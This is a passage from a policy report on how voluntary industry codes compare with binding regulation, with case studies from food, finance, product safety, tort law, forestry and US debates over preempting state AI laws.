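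The makers of milk drinks were volunteering under an unusually believable threat of regulation, so their results may not show that voluntary targets work well wherever sugar is easy to remove. They had just watched the rest of the industry be taxed, and the government had said it would review their exemption in 2020 in light of their progress. No comparable tax threatened the makers of cakes. The levy and the voluntary programme also influenced each other more generally. Gressier, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Supply- and demand-side drivers of the change in the sugar density*, treat them as parts of one package, which also made shoppers more aware of how much sugar they were eating. Some of the voluntary programme's small success may therefore be due to the levy.

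The government has since carried out its threat against milk drinks, despite their progress. In November 2025 it decided to end their exemption from January 2028 and lower the levy's threshold to 4.5 grams (UK government, *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, 2025). Foods missed their target by far more but remain untaxed. The government says taxing them would be difficult in practice, and it plans to require large food companies to report how much healthy food they sell.

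The voluntary programme's 3.5% cut was a small gain if ministers were never going to tax biscuits. But if the levy's early success would otherwise have led them to extend it to a few sweet foods around 2020, the programme gave the makers of those foods several more years without a tax.

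## What did self-regulation do in finance?

Unlike makers of sugary food, financial firms can do enormous damage in a week, some of it to taxpayers who never dealt with them. Legislators usually act after such a crisis, so several weak codes in finance ended abruptly and were replaced by binding rules.

### The derivatives framework

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Some trade on regulated exchanges, while others, called over-the-counter derivatives, are private deals between a dealer and a customer. In the early 1990s American securities firms sold over-the-counter derivatives through affiliates that no federal agency supervised. In April 1994 the leading firms offered to report voluntarily to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A month later Congress's auditors called for action to protect the financial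 system, and members of Congress introduced several bills that year. Heavy losses bankrupted Orange County, California, in December and the British bank Barings in February 1995.

On 9 March 1995 six investment banks, including Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers, announced a voluntary framework for their derivatives business. They hoped to prevent a crackdown by Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995). Every quarter, each firm would report its 20 largest derivatives deals to the SEC and to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures exchanges. Customers would appear only as code numbers, but regulators could ask for a name if the same number kept appearing. The firms would estimate their possible losses with their own computer models, and an outside auditor would check that they followed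 the framework.

Two Democrats who had pressed for oversight, John Dingell and Edward Markey, gave the framework a mixed review in a letter from the House Committee on Commerce (1995). They thought the reporting was probably the best part and the guidelines on selling to customers the worst. In one place the firms had agreed to give new customers a written statement of the risks, but in another they only "should consider providing" it. The guidelines also called for a good-faith effort to do certain calculations accurately, and they wondered when a firm would want to do them inaccurately. They asked the SEC how anyone would enforce the framework if a firm ignored it.

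The framework probably did little to stop a law in 1995, because the threat of one had already faded. Dingell had chaired the committee the previous August, but the Republicans had since won control of Congress. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, whose staff had helped to draft the framework, did not want legislation either. He told reporters, "I would not know precisely what to ask for." The framework gave him an alternative to point to, but he might have opposed a law even without it.

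The bigger fight came in May 1998, when the CFTC, then chaired by Brooksley Born, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a paper asking for comments on whether its rules needed to change. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Levitt objected the same day in a *Joint Statement* (1998), expressing "grave concerns" and questioning whether the CFTC had authority over this market. The Treasury then drafted a bill that would have stopped the CFTC from acting, as Born told a Senate committee in July (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

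That September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to organise a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions. A few weeks later, Congress nevertheless suspended the CFTC's power to write new rules for the market. In December 2000, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act exempted most over-the-counter derivatives between large, sophisticated parties from regulation.

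Lobbying played a part in this. Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* repeats an account of a phone call in which Lawrence Summers, then at the Treasury, told Born that 13 bankers in his office were predicting the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. But the officials also had their own reasons. The SEC maintained that ordinary swaps, a common type of derivative, were not futures. If the CFTC decided that they were, customers might try to escape losing contracts by arguing that the contracts had been illegal. Many officials also believed that large firms could look after themselves.

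The voluntary framework is the weakest of the three explanations. In 1998, the officials publicly objected on the grounds of legal authority and market disruption, and they could have made the same objections without the framework. Its influence is clearest in 1995, when Levitt presented self-regulation as the best approach. At most, the framework kept the issue quiet for three years while the market grew and the industry gained more to defend.

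The framework also covered the wrong firms. Its six firms did not include the insurer AIG, which nearly collapsed in September 2008, largely because one of its units had sold derivatives that insured other firms against losses on mortgage securities. The US government eventually committed about $182 billion to AIG. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made dealers register, report their trades and pass standard contracts through clearing houses, which hold collateral in case one side can't pay. These rules came 15 years after the framework, but the exemption of 2000 accounts for most of the delay after 2000. The exemption took away powers that a more worried regulator could have used, which a voluntary code can't do alone.

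### Voluntary supervision of investment banks

In 2004 the same group of firms came under regulatory threat from a European Union directive. It required foreign financial groups to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group, or face restrictions on their European business. No American agency had that authority over the five largest investment banks: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The SEC therefore created a voluntary programme for them.

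A bank that joined let the SEC inspect and monitor the entire group. In return, its brokerage arm could use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital it needed to hold. The group had to keep capital equal to at least 10% of its assets, weighted by risk, or warn the SEC. It also had to hold enough cash and saleable assets to survive a year without unsecured loans.

This code was demanding on paper, with numerical standards, a public supervisor and all five of the main firms taking part. But in March 2008 Bear Stearns ran out of money within days, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. The SEC Office of Inspector General found in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) that Bear had been meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. The liquidity test assumed that a bank in trouble would lose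 its unsecured loans, but Bear's lenders also refused to make secured loans, even against good collateral.

The inspector general also found that the SEC's staff had noticed many of the dangers and done little about them:

- They knew that Bear's holdings of mortgage securities had grown beyond its own internal limits, but did not try to reduce them.
- They knew that Bear had borrowed heavily. The programme set no limit on borrowing relative to capital, and the staff did not ask Bear to cut back.
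- They let the banks' internal auditors do work that the rules reserved for outside auditors.
- The SEC admitted four of the five banks, including Bear, before finishing its inspections of them.

Determining what caused Bear's collapse was outside the audit's scope, so the audit can't show that better supervision would have prevented it. The old rule for brokers let them choose between a 15-to-1 debt limit and a different test, and the largest brokers had long used the other test. People who claim that the programme simply abolished a cap on borrowing are therefore mistaken.

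SEC chairman Christopher Cox announced the end of the programme on 26 September 2008. By then Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's mandatory supervision. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the programme from the start. *No more investment banks, says SEC* reported that he also blamed Congress for never giving any agency authority over these groups.

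Cox had an interest in this explanation because it moved the blame from his agency to the law. The staff had more leverage than he implied, since a bank that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and faced trouble in Europe. The audit describes staff missing chances to push Bear, not Bear threatening to leave when pushed. Mandatory supervision did not guarantee safety either. Citigroup needed $45 billion of public capital even though the Federal Reserve already supervised it.

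Whether the programme did net harm depends on how the banks would have responded to the European directive without it. If they would have accepted some restrictions in Europe, even lax American supervision was a small gain. If they would have asked Congress for a proper supervisor to protect their European business, the programme removed their reason to ask. It may also have given false reassurance. Three weeks after the rescue, Cox still said Bear had been well capitalised, which was true by the programme's own measure.

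### The rating agencies' code

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the grade, which creates the same conflict of interest as in private food audits. Politicians began to consider regulation after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, because the main agencies had rated its debt as safe until four days before. In February 2004 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to look into a law regulating the agencies.

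In December 2004, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of national market regulators, issued its *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* after consulting investors, borrowers and the agencies themselves (IOSCO, 2004). Each agency would publish its own version and either follow the common provisions or explain why it did not. IOSCO had no power to punish an agency that did neither.

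The evidence that this code delayed a binding rule is unusually direct. In January 2006 the Commission decided that Europe needed no new law for the time being, citing the code as one reason. When IOSCO reviewed the code after two years, it reported praise from investors, governments and the rating agencies. The large agencies had mostly adopted it, while adoption among smaller ones varied.

Over the same period the agencies gave top ratings to thousands of securities built from risky American mortgages, and many of those securities lost most of their value in 2007 and 2008. The Commission then changed its mind and proposed a regulation in November 2008, objecting that the code had no means of enforcement. The EU adopted the regulation in September 2009.

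| Subject | Code of 2004 | EU regulation of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts and fees | Analysts stay out of fee negotiations | The same, as a legal duty |
| Consulting | Keep it separate from rating | No advice to rated borrowers on their structure or assets |
| Methods and track record | Publish them | The same, plus a yearly transparency report |
| Rotation of analysts | No fixed limit | Lead analysts move on after four years |
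| Complex securities | No separate label | Ratings carry a distinguishing symbol |
| Enforcement | Explain any departure | Registration, inspections and penalties |

The code therefore worked as a first draft of the regulation, which kept much of its content and added what it lacked. Like the code, the regulation let borrowers pay for their own ratings, which was the most criticised feature of the business. This could be a ceiling effect, but nobody had found a popular replacement, since investors who pay for a rating can't easily stop others from using it.

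The delay may have mattered less than it seems from the dates. The EU took ten months to pass its regulation and didn't register the main agencies until 2011. If the Commission had proposed a similar law in January 2006 and the EU had moved at the same speed, it would have registered them in 2008, after they had issued most of the bad ratings. Without pressure from the crisis, the law would probably have been weaker too. The United States passed a law in 2006, and it barred the SEC from regulating the agencies' methods.

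The code's international reach did some good. Few countries had any law on rating agencies in 2004, as IOSCO later pointed out, so in most places there was no existing law for the code to compete with.

### Refunds for scam victims

In Britain, evidence from a voluntary code on bank scams led to the code's replacement. In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as their bank. Banks have long had to refund people whose accounts were hacked, but the law did not require refunds for people who had approved the payment themselves. The consumer group Which? made a formal complaint about this in 2016. British law implementing an EU directive prevented the Payment Systems Regulator from ordering refunds, so the regulator brought banks and consumer groups together to write a code.

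The code took effect on 28 May 2019. Banks that signed had to refund a victim unless an exception applied, for instance if the customer had ignored an effective warning or had no reasonable basis for trusting the payee. They also had to supply data on their refunds. Nine banking groups had signed by early 2021, covering more than 85% of transactions on Faster Payments, the payment system used for most of the scams.

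Refunds rose, but much less than the code's wording suggested they would. The early figures below come from the Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams* (2021). The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises regulators, quoted the first range between banks. Later averages come from the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2024) and its *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). The 2023 range comes from Finextra's *PSR stands firm over reimbursement model for APP fraud*.

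| Period | Share of losses returned | Lowest and highest firm |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019, before the code | 19% | Not published |
| May to December 2019 | 41% | 6% and 63% (to February 2020) |
| January to June 2020 | 38% | 18% and 64% (whole year) |
| July to December 2020 | 49% | 18% and 64% (whole year) |
| 2023 | 67% | 9% and 88% |
| January to 7 October 2024 | 60% | 24% and 85% |

The 2019 and 2020 figures under the code cover only its members, while the last two rows cover the 14 largest banking groups, whether or not they had signed. Better recording may also explain part of the first-year rise. Still, membership seems to have made a difference. In 2023 members refunded 68% of losses and other large banks refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The 17% excludes TSB, which never signed the code but had its own refund guarantee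 and refunded 88%, more than any member. Including TSB raises the non-members' figure to 48%.

The differences between members' refund rates damaged the code's reputation more than the low average did. Careless victims might have explained a low average, but the members had broadly similar customers, so carelessness couldn't easily explain why one bank refunded 18% and another 64%. The regulator concluded that banks were probably interpreting the exceptions differently. Other evidence supported this. The body that ran the code had found that all nine members needed to improve their warnings, and the ombudsman often overturned banks' refusals.

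Officials used these figures at each step towards a law. Without common reporting, each refusal to refund a customer would have looked like a private dispute with a bank. The regulator published its analysis in February 2021, weeks after the end of Britain's post-Brexit transition made a change in the law possible. In March a Treasury minister told Parliament that the code had helped, but that banks interpreted it differently and not all had joined (Agnew, *Electronic Funds Transfer*, 2021). By November the Payment Systems Regulator was proposing compulsory refunds. The UK government's *Government approach to authorised push payment scam reimbursement* (2022) gave the same two reasons for legislating, and Parliament passed the necessary Act in 2023.

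The figures had less effect on the banks. From October 2023 the regulator published each large bank's record on fraud by name, hoping that embarrassment and lost customers would push the banks to improve. Frontier Economics found that banks used the data to compare themselves with competitors, but little evidence that publication changed how they prevented fraud or treated victims.

Compulsory refunds began on 7 October 2024. All firms that offer accounts on Faster Payments must refund eligible victims, usually within five working days and up to £85,000. Which? reports in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that the regulator cut this limit from a planned £415,000 after banks objected. Firms can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, but that test is harder for a bank to meet than the code's exceptions. The bank that receives the money now pays half the refund. Under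 the code it generally paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to close accounts that fraudsters were using.

By March 2026 firms had returned 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). That figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because it excludes claims outside the scheme. On a more consistent measure, Frontier Economics estimates that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses. The share refunded still varied widely between firms, from 21% to 94%, partly because firms differed in how they recorded claims and in how many claims fell outside the rules.

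Fraud seems to have fallen. The value of these scams was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year, compared with extra costs to firms of £44 million to £56 million. Fraud fell most at the firms that had had the most, as one would expect if the new liability was working. But every firm came under the rule at once, so there is no comparison group, and losses had already dropped by 18% between the first halves of 2023 and 2024. Banks may have been preparing for the rule, or the fraud may have been declining anyway. However, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted a 19% rise in 2025. It dates each scam by when the bank closed the claim, so its total includes older frauds.

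The British code was weaker than the law that followed, but it was almost certainly better than nothing. If the refund rates are roughly comparable, the code and other voluntary efforts raised refunds from 19% to 54%, about three quarters of the total gain, and the law added another 11 points. The voluntary share of the total benefit is lower, because the law probably also prevented some fraud. But by the formula used earlier, even a code worth half as much as the law would do net harm only if it caused more than half of the wait for the law. That wait lasted a little over five years. EU law accounts for the first 19 months, and the regulator began work on a replacement almost as soon as it could.

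### How weak codes end

In the other three cases, officials acted only after the 2008 crisis. Goldman and Morgan Stanley came under mandatory supervision within a week of Lehman's bankruptcy, European rating agencies got a binding rule within a year, and derivatives dealers got one within two years. The crisis overcame opposition that had held for a decade or more, but by then millions of people had lost jobs, homes or savings.

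Officials didn't need a crisis to see that the scam refund code was falling short, because the harm was frequent and easy to count. Banks recorded about 150,000 cases in 2020, so a year of data was enough. Investment banks fail so rarely that a useless safety standard and a good one can produce the same record for years. Bear Stearns met its capital requirement every month until it collapsed. When harm is rare and very large, officials can't wait for a count of failures, so they have to judge a code by testing its assumptions.

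A code can also collapse without any law taking its place. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks, which promised to align their lending with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and grew to more than 140 members. Republican politicians in the United States accused such alliances of breaking competition law, and the six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025. The remaining members loosened the alliance's temperature goal in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. In October the members voted to end the alliance as a membership body and keep only its guidance.

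Political pressure made joining the alliance riskier for these banks than staying out, whereas the threat of regulation usually pushes firms to join voluntary schemes. The alliance's failure did not make a binding rule more likely, because the politicians who helped bring it down also opposed binding rules.

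## How can a voluntary standard become a legal ceiling?

Most of the financial codes lasted only until officials were determined enough to pass a law. A code can last much longer when the law protects it. Some statutes make a regulator rely on a voluntary standard, and others shield the firms that follow one. Courts sometimes accept an industry's usual practice as careful enough. A national government can also override stricter local laws.

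### When a regulator has to defer

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can write binding rules for most household products, but since 1981 Congress has required it to defer to adequate industry standards. Under the statute, as published on the government's GovInfo site, the agency "shall rely upon voluntary consumer product safety standards" if following the standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and firms are likely to comply substantially. In *Finnbin, LLC v. CPSC*, a 2022 case reproduced by Hall Approved, a federal appeals court explained that the agency "must stay its hand" when both conditions are met.

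Before issuing a rule, the agency therefore has to show that the industry's standard is inadequate or that firms will not follow it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a standard counts once the body that wrote it gives final approval, even if the standard takes effect much later, so an industry can end a rulemaking before any firm has changed a product.

This test compares the voluntary standard with an adequate level of safety, not with what a binding rule could achieve. Suppose the battery makers adopt the better version of their code, which prevents 30 injuries a year, while a binding rule would prevent 60. If the agency considers 30 an adequate reduction and expects firms to comply, it has to stop work on the rule. The 30 additional injuries that the rule would have prevented continue every year, and the agency can't act on them unless it changes its mind about what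 is adequate.

### Window blind cords

Young children can strangle on the cords that raise and lower window blinds, and may lose consciousness within 15 seconds. CPSC staff began pressing manufacturers for a standard in 1995. The manufacturers' trade association adopted one the next year, as Judge Pan (2023) recounts in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. The standard limited the length of cords, required warnings and eliminated cords that ended in a loop. The association has since revised it seven times.

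The 2018 revision went furthest, requiring stock blinds, which are sold ready-made, to have no cords, inaccessible cords or cords no longer than eight inches. But buyers could still order long cords on custom-made blinds, which made up about 44% of unit sales. The industry had said in 2017 that it would start work on custom cords within six months of the end of 2018, but it missed that deadline, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2022).

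The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) lists 209 strangulations and near misses, 100 of them fatal, among children aged eight and under from 2009 to 2021. Reported deaths averaged 8.8 a year from 2009 to 2014 and 6.8 a year from 2015 to 2020. The agency warns against reading trends into these reports because they are incomplete. The reports also don't give the age of the blinds, which typically last seven to fifteen years, so they can't show how well the standard worked. Staff could identify only 86 of the products as stock or custom, and 36 of those were custom.

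In November 2022 the commissioners voted unanimously to hold custom blinds to the same requirements as stock ones. They found that firms were following the industry standard but that it did not protect children well enough. For example, it allowed continuous loops of cord if the product came with a device to hold the loop taut. Customers had to fix this device to the wall themselves, and several children had been injured by blinds that had one. In January 2022, the month the agency proposed its rule, the industry had first presented a stricter draft standard for custom blinds. The draft eliminated free-hanging cords but let a retractable cord extend by up to 36 inches.

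The trade association sued two days after the rule was published, arguing that the rule "ignores the fact that safety incidents have steadily declined" under the voluntary standard (WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule*). The US Chamber of Commerce supported the association, arguing that the agency had to defer to the standard (Jones Day's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce files amicus brief challenging Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023)).

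The court disagreed about the standard. Pan wrote that the agency had properly weighed both the 2018 version and the new draft, and could aim to eliminate the risk instead of merely reducing it. But in September 2023 the court struck the rule down for other reasons:

- The agency had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of the benefits.
- It had calculated the cost to makers of custom blinds from the prices of stock blinds, which are cheaper.
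- It had given firms 180 days to comply, although its own staff and at least 401 commenters thought this too short.

The duty to defer therefore did not defeat the rule, but it may have delayed it. In 2014 the agency agreed to consider a rule in response to a petition from consumer groups, but it did not propose one for custom blinds until 2022. By the end of that year, Canada already had a rule for all blinds. A duty to defer gives a cautious agency a lawful reason to wait while an industry committee works on its next draft. However, the agency would have needed a sound cost estimate even without a voluntary standard, and it could have moved faster under the same statute.

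The standard also did some good by removing long cords from most new stock blinds. Its 2018 and 2022 revisions both came after the agency had begun work on a rule, which suggests that the threat of regulation helped. The Consumer Federation of America points out that children kept dying while the case was in court, including a two-year-old in July 2023. The rule might not have saved that child, because it applied only to new blinds. Most of the harm from the delay will come later, as families keep using the corded blinds that firms sold in the meantime.

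The agency has had more success giving legal force to standards the industry already accepts. The CPSC's *Window Coverings 15j Rule FAQs* explains that a second rule in 2022 put stock blinds with hazardous cords on a list of "substantial product hazards". The statute reserves this list for hazards that a voluntary standard already addresses effectively. Listing a hazard lets the agency enforce the industry's standard against firms that ignore it, but the agency can't use the list to demand more than the standard does. In 2026 the agency proposed changes to the list that would also affect custom blinds with long or looped cords, according to PolicyRisk's *CPSC Wants Your Take on Toddler Bed Safety Tweaks* (2026). The group Parents for Window Blind Safety was still calling for mandatory standards that October (Targeted News Service).

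### When a court asks what other firms do

A code can also influence what courts demand after an accident. In a negligence case, an injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under American law, the usual practice of similar firms, which lawyers call custom, is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive.

In the classic case, the tugboats *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after hearing radio forecasts, but the captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their own radios, which were broken. Only one tug company supplied its boats with radios at the time, so the tugs' owner could argue that it had done what nearly everyone else did.

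The appeals court held the owner liable in 1932. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A reliable radio cost little compared with a barge full of coal. Hand concluded that courts, not the industry, have the final say on what reasonable care requires.

A code can help either side in such a case. Suppose one of the battery packs burns down a house. If the maker tested the pack, it will tell the jury that it followed the industry's code. The homeowner can reply that the code was too weak, but then has to persuade the jury that a whole industry was careless, which usually means paying expert witnesses. If the maker skipped the test, the homeowner can use the code as evidence that the danger was well known and that most competitors took a precaution against it.

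Weak codes help firms more than they help the people those firms injure. A plaintiff can rarely prove that a firm broke a promise to take "appropriate steps", but the firm can still tell the jury that it complied. A breach is much easier to prove when the code sets a strict pass mark. Companies know this, so their lawyers may advise them to write vague codes. Some courts have been reluctant to use a firm's internal rules against it because doing so could punish firms for setting high standards.

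In medical cases, American courts have traditionally judged doctors by the customary practice of their profession, so a doctor who follows it is rarely found negligent. The Washington Supreme Court made an exception in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma because the disease is rare at that age. The court still held two of them liable for failing to test a woman who lost much of her sight, because the test was cheap and harmless. Most other states did not follow this decision, and in many of them professional custom remains close to a legal ceiling on the care doctors must provide.

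The *T.J. Hooper* rule protects against a ceiling effect, but courts apply it only after someone has been harmed and can prove the cause. For AI, industry custom may also be hard to identify, because each company writes its own framework.

### When following a code protects a firm

A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects a firm from liability or penalties if it follows a particular standard. It protects the firm more than following custom does, because the jury may no longer be able to decide that the standard was too low.

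Ohio adopted a legal safe harbour for data security in 2018. If a business is sued for inadequate security after a data breach, it can defend itself by showing that it reasonably followed a recognised framework, such as the voluntary one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law does not require businesses to follow a framework. Its supporters wanted to reward good security instead, and such a reward could persuade many firms to improve.

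A safe harbour that protects firms from liability if they follow a voluntary code can remove their reason to do more than the code requires. Suppose a better separator would add $2 to the cost of a battery pack and prevent an average of $5 in fire damage. Under ordinary negligence law, a court could hold a firm liable for leaving it out, so the firm has good reason to fit one. But if the code does not mention separators, a firm protected by the safe harbour can save the $2 while its customers bear the $5 loss.

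Whether a safe harbour becomes a ceiling depends largely on who controls the standard. Under Ohio's safe harbour, a public body writes the best-known framework, and businesses have a year to comply when it changes, so the level of protection can rise without a new law. The federal safe harbour for children's online privacy is stricter. Industry groups can write their own programmes, but each must protect children at least as well as the binding rule does, and the Federal Trade Commission must approve it and can later withdraw that approval. If the battery makers' association controlled the text of a safe harbour, it could lower the standard of care for its own members.

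Legislators have considered similar arrangements for AI. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. The European Union gives developers less protection. Developers of general-purpose models can use an official code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, but they must still obey the Act, and its regulators can still fine them.

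### When a national standard displaces local ones

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress often writes a federal standard as a floor, which lets states demand more. If Congress forbids states to demand more, the standard is also a ceiling, and any weakness in it applies to the whole country.

Vermont's compulsory labels for genetically modified food, for example, took effect on 1 July 2016. Four weeks later, a federal law overrode them with a national standard that let companies put the information behind a scannable code. Companies did not have to comply until 2022. Scientists have generally found approved modified foods as safe as other foods, so the delay probably did little harm to health, but the same could happen with a more dangerous product.

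A federal standard can also block lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a rule that had let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints and introduce them gradually. The Court held, five to four, that an injured driver could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag, because a duty to install one would have removed that choice.

Neither a voluntary code nor an executive order can override a state law on its own. The Trump administration has therefore tried to discourage state AI laws while asking Congress for a federal one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the main steps. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended limiting some federal funds for states with burdensome AI rules. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March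 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state ones. Congress had already dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans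 for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling".

The draft would be binding and carry a serious penalty, but it builds on the companies' voluntary practice of publishing frameworks. Each developer would disclose the thresholds it used to judge whether a model posed a catastrophic risk. If those thresholds were too lenient, a state could not impose stricter ones on model development until the override expired. The time limit matters because, as in the earlier calculations, most of the damage from a weakened rule comes from how long it lasts. But three years is a long time in AI, and Congress could extend the override.

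Illinois's law is an example of what an override could prevent. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement. Illinois later included it in its own law, which it could not have done under the ten-year ban. Trahan's office says the June draft would move auditing standards to the federal level, so the idea might survive. But no state could try another new requirement like this while the override lasted.

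### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a single standard make the serious argument that a company trains a model once and offers it across the country, so it can't easily build one version for Illinois and another for Texas. If states disagree, the strictest large state may in effect set policy for everyone. CSIS found that state laws have much in common but differ in definitions and scope. Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. New York's is 72 hours, while California's depends on severity. Each difference costs money to track and may not improve safety.

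The federal government may also be better able than the states to judge the risks. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Federal agencies also hold classified information about biological and nuclear weapons that states generally lack. Trahan's office argues in a document that standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection "can be better implemented at the federal level". Obernolte says a clear national framework would protect people while keeping the United States ahead in AI.

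These are good reasons for a federal law, and the case for an override is strongest if that law is at least as protective as the state laws it replaces. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who opposed the June draft's override, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". CSIS also sees value in a federal law that reduces fragmentation, but wants Congress to learn from the states' experiments.

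A Senate proposal reported in September 2026 would offer more in exchange for the override. Stan (2026), relaying Reuters reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that developers would have a legal duty to design their most capable models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Such a law could protect people better than any state's disclosure rules. But the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have. If they weakened that power and kept the override, the bargain would look much worse.

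House plans from November 2026 would instead keep stronger state laws in force. The federal standard would then be a floor, so even a weak one would not limit what states could require. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which supporters of a single standard want to eliminate.

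## What makes a weak code grow stronger?

Firms and regulators revise voluntary codes often, but a longer code isn't necessarily a stricter one. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, noticed that researchers who disagreed about whether forestry codes were getting stricter were often measuring different things. They separate three of them:

- Scope is the range of issues that a code covers.
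- Prescriptiveness is how little choice the code leaves. A compulsory limit is the most prescriptive kind of rule. A duty to write a plan is less so, and a suggestion less still.
- The performance level is the limit itself, such as the largest area that a company may clear of trees at once.

The battery makers could widen the scope of their code by adding a chapter on recycling, but that wouldn't prevent any fires. They could make the code more prescriptive by replacing "appropriate steps" with a duty to withhold any pack that fails the test, and they could raise the performance level by making the test harder to pass. A code can also gain force without any change to its text if inspectors start checking compliance or a law starts to penalise breaches.

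### Two labels for wood

After governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty in 1992, leading environmental groups turned instead to labels for wood from well-managed forests, according to *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007). They backed the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which began in 1993. A year later the American timber industry launched a rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). The two programs together cover about a third of the commercially harvested timberland in the United States.

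Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the two American standards on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016. The standards covered similar issues, and the scope of each hardly changed. But the industry's label, the SFI, often used similar language to set much weaker requirements. In old-growth forest, the FSC required companies to leave the oldest trees standing, while the SFI required them to support conservation programmes. The FSC also prohibited most conversion of forest to other uses, on which the SFI had no specific policy.

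Both standards became more prescriptive, the FSC's more so than the SFI's. In 2010, both organisations made large revisions, and requirements changed on 27 issues. On 21 of these, the label that already had the more prescriptive rule moved further ahead. The FSC mostly added ecological requirements that cost companies money. The SFI moved ahead on matters such as training workers, educating the public and wasting less of each felled tree, which many companies might have done anyway.

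Competition therefore didn't weaken both labels, but the industry's label still fell short of its rival. Competition may have pushed the SFI to cover the same subjects as the FSC, so that buyers would see the labels as comparable. The best sign that it also raised standards came in 2015, when the SFI tightened its rules on chemicals, plantations and harvesting on tribal land. All three changes probably cost companies money, and they narrowed the gap with the FSC. This comparison can't show how either label would have developed without the other.

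Campaigners also pressed the SFI directly. *SFI "Greenwashing" Complaint Filed with Federal Trade Commission* (2013) describes a complaint by ForestEthics and Greenpeace. When the SFI tightened its standard after a regular five-year review, ForestEthics published a report on Canadian forests. The report found that SFI auditors were less rigorous than FSC auditors and asked for fewer corrections (KSL's *Timber group updates green label forestry standards*).

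Judge-Lord and colleagues studied only the written rules, and the differences in practice may be smaller. *Comparing certification standards in the U.S* reports that the two labels and a third had similar effects on chemical use and streamside vegetation.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The nuclear industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a presidential panel, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

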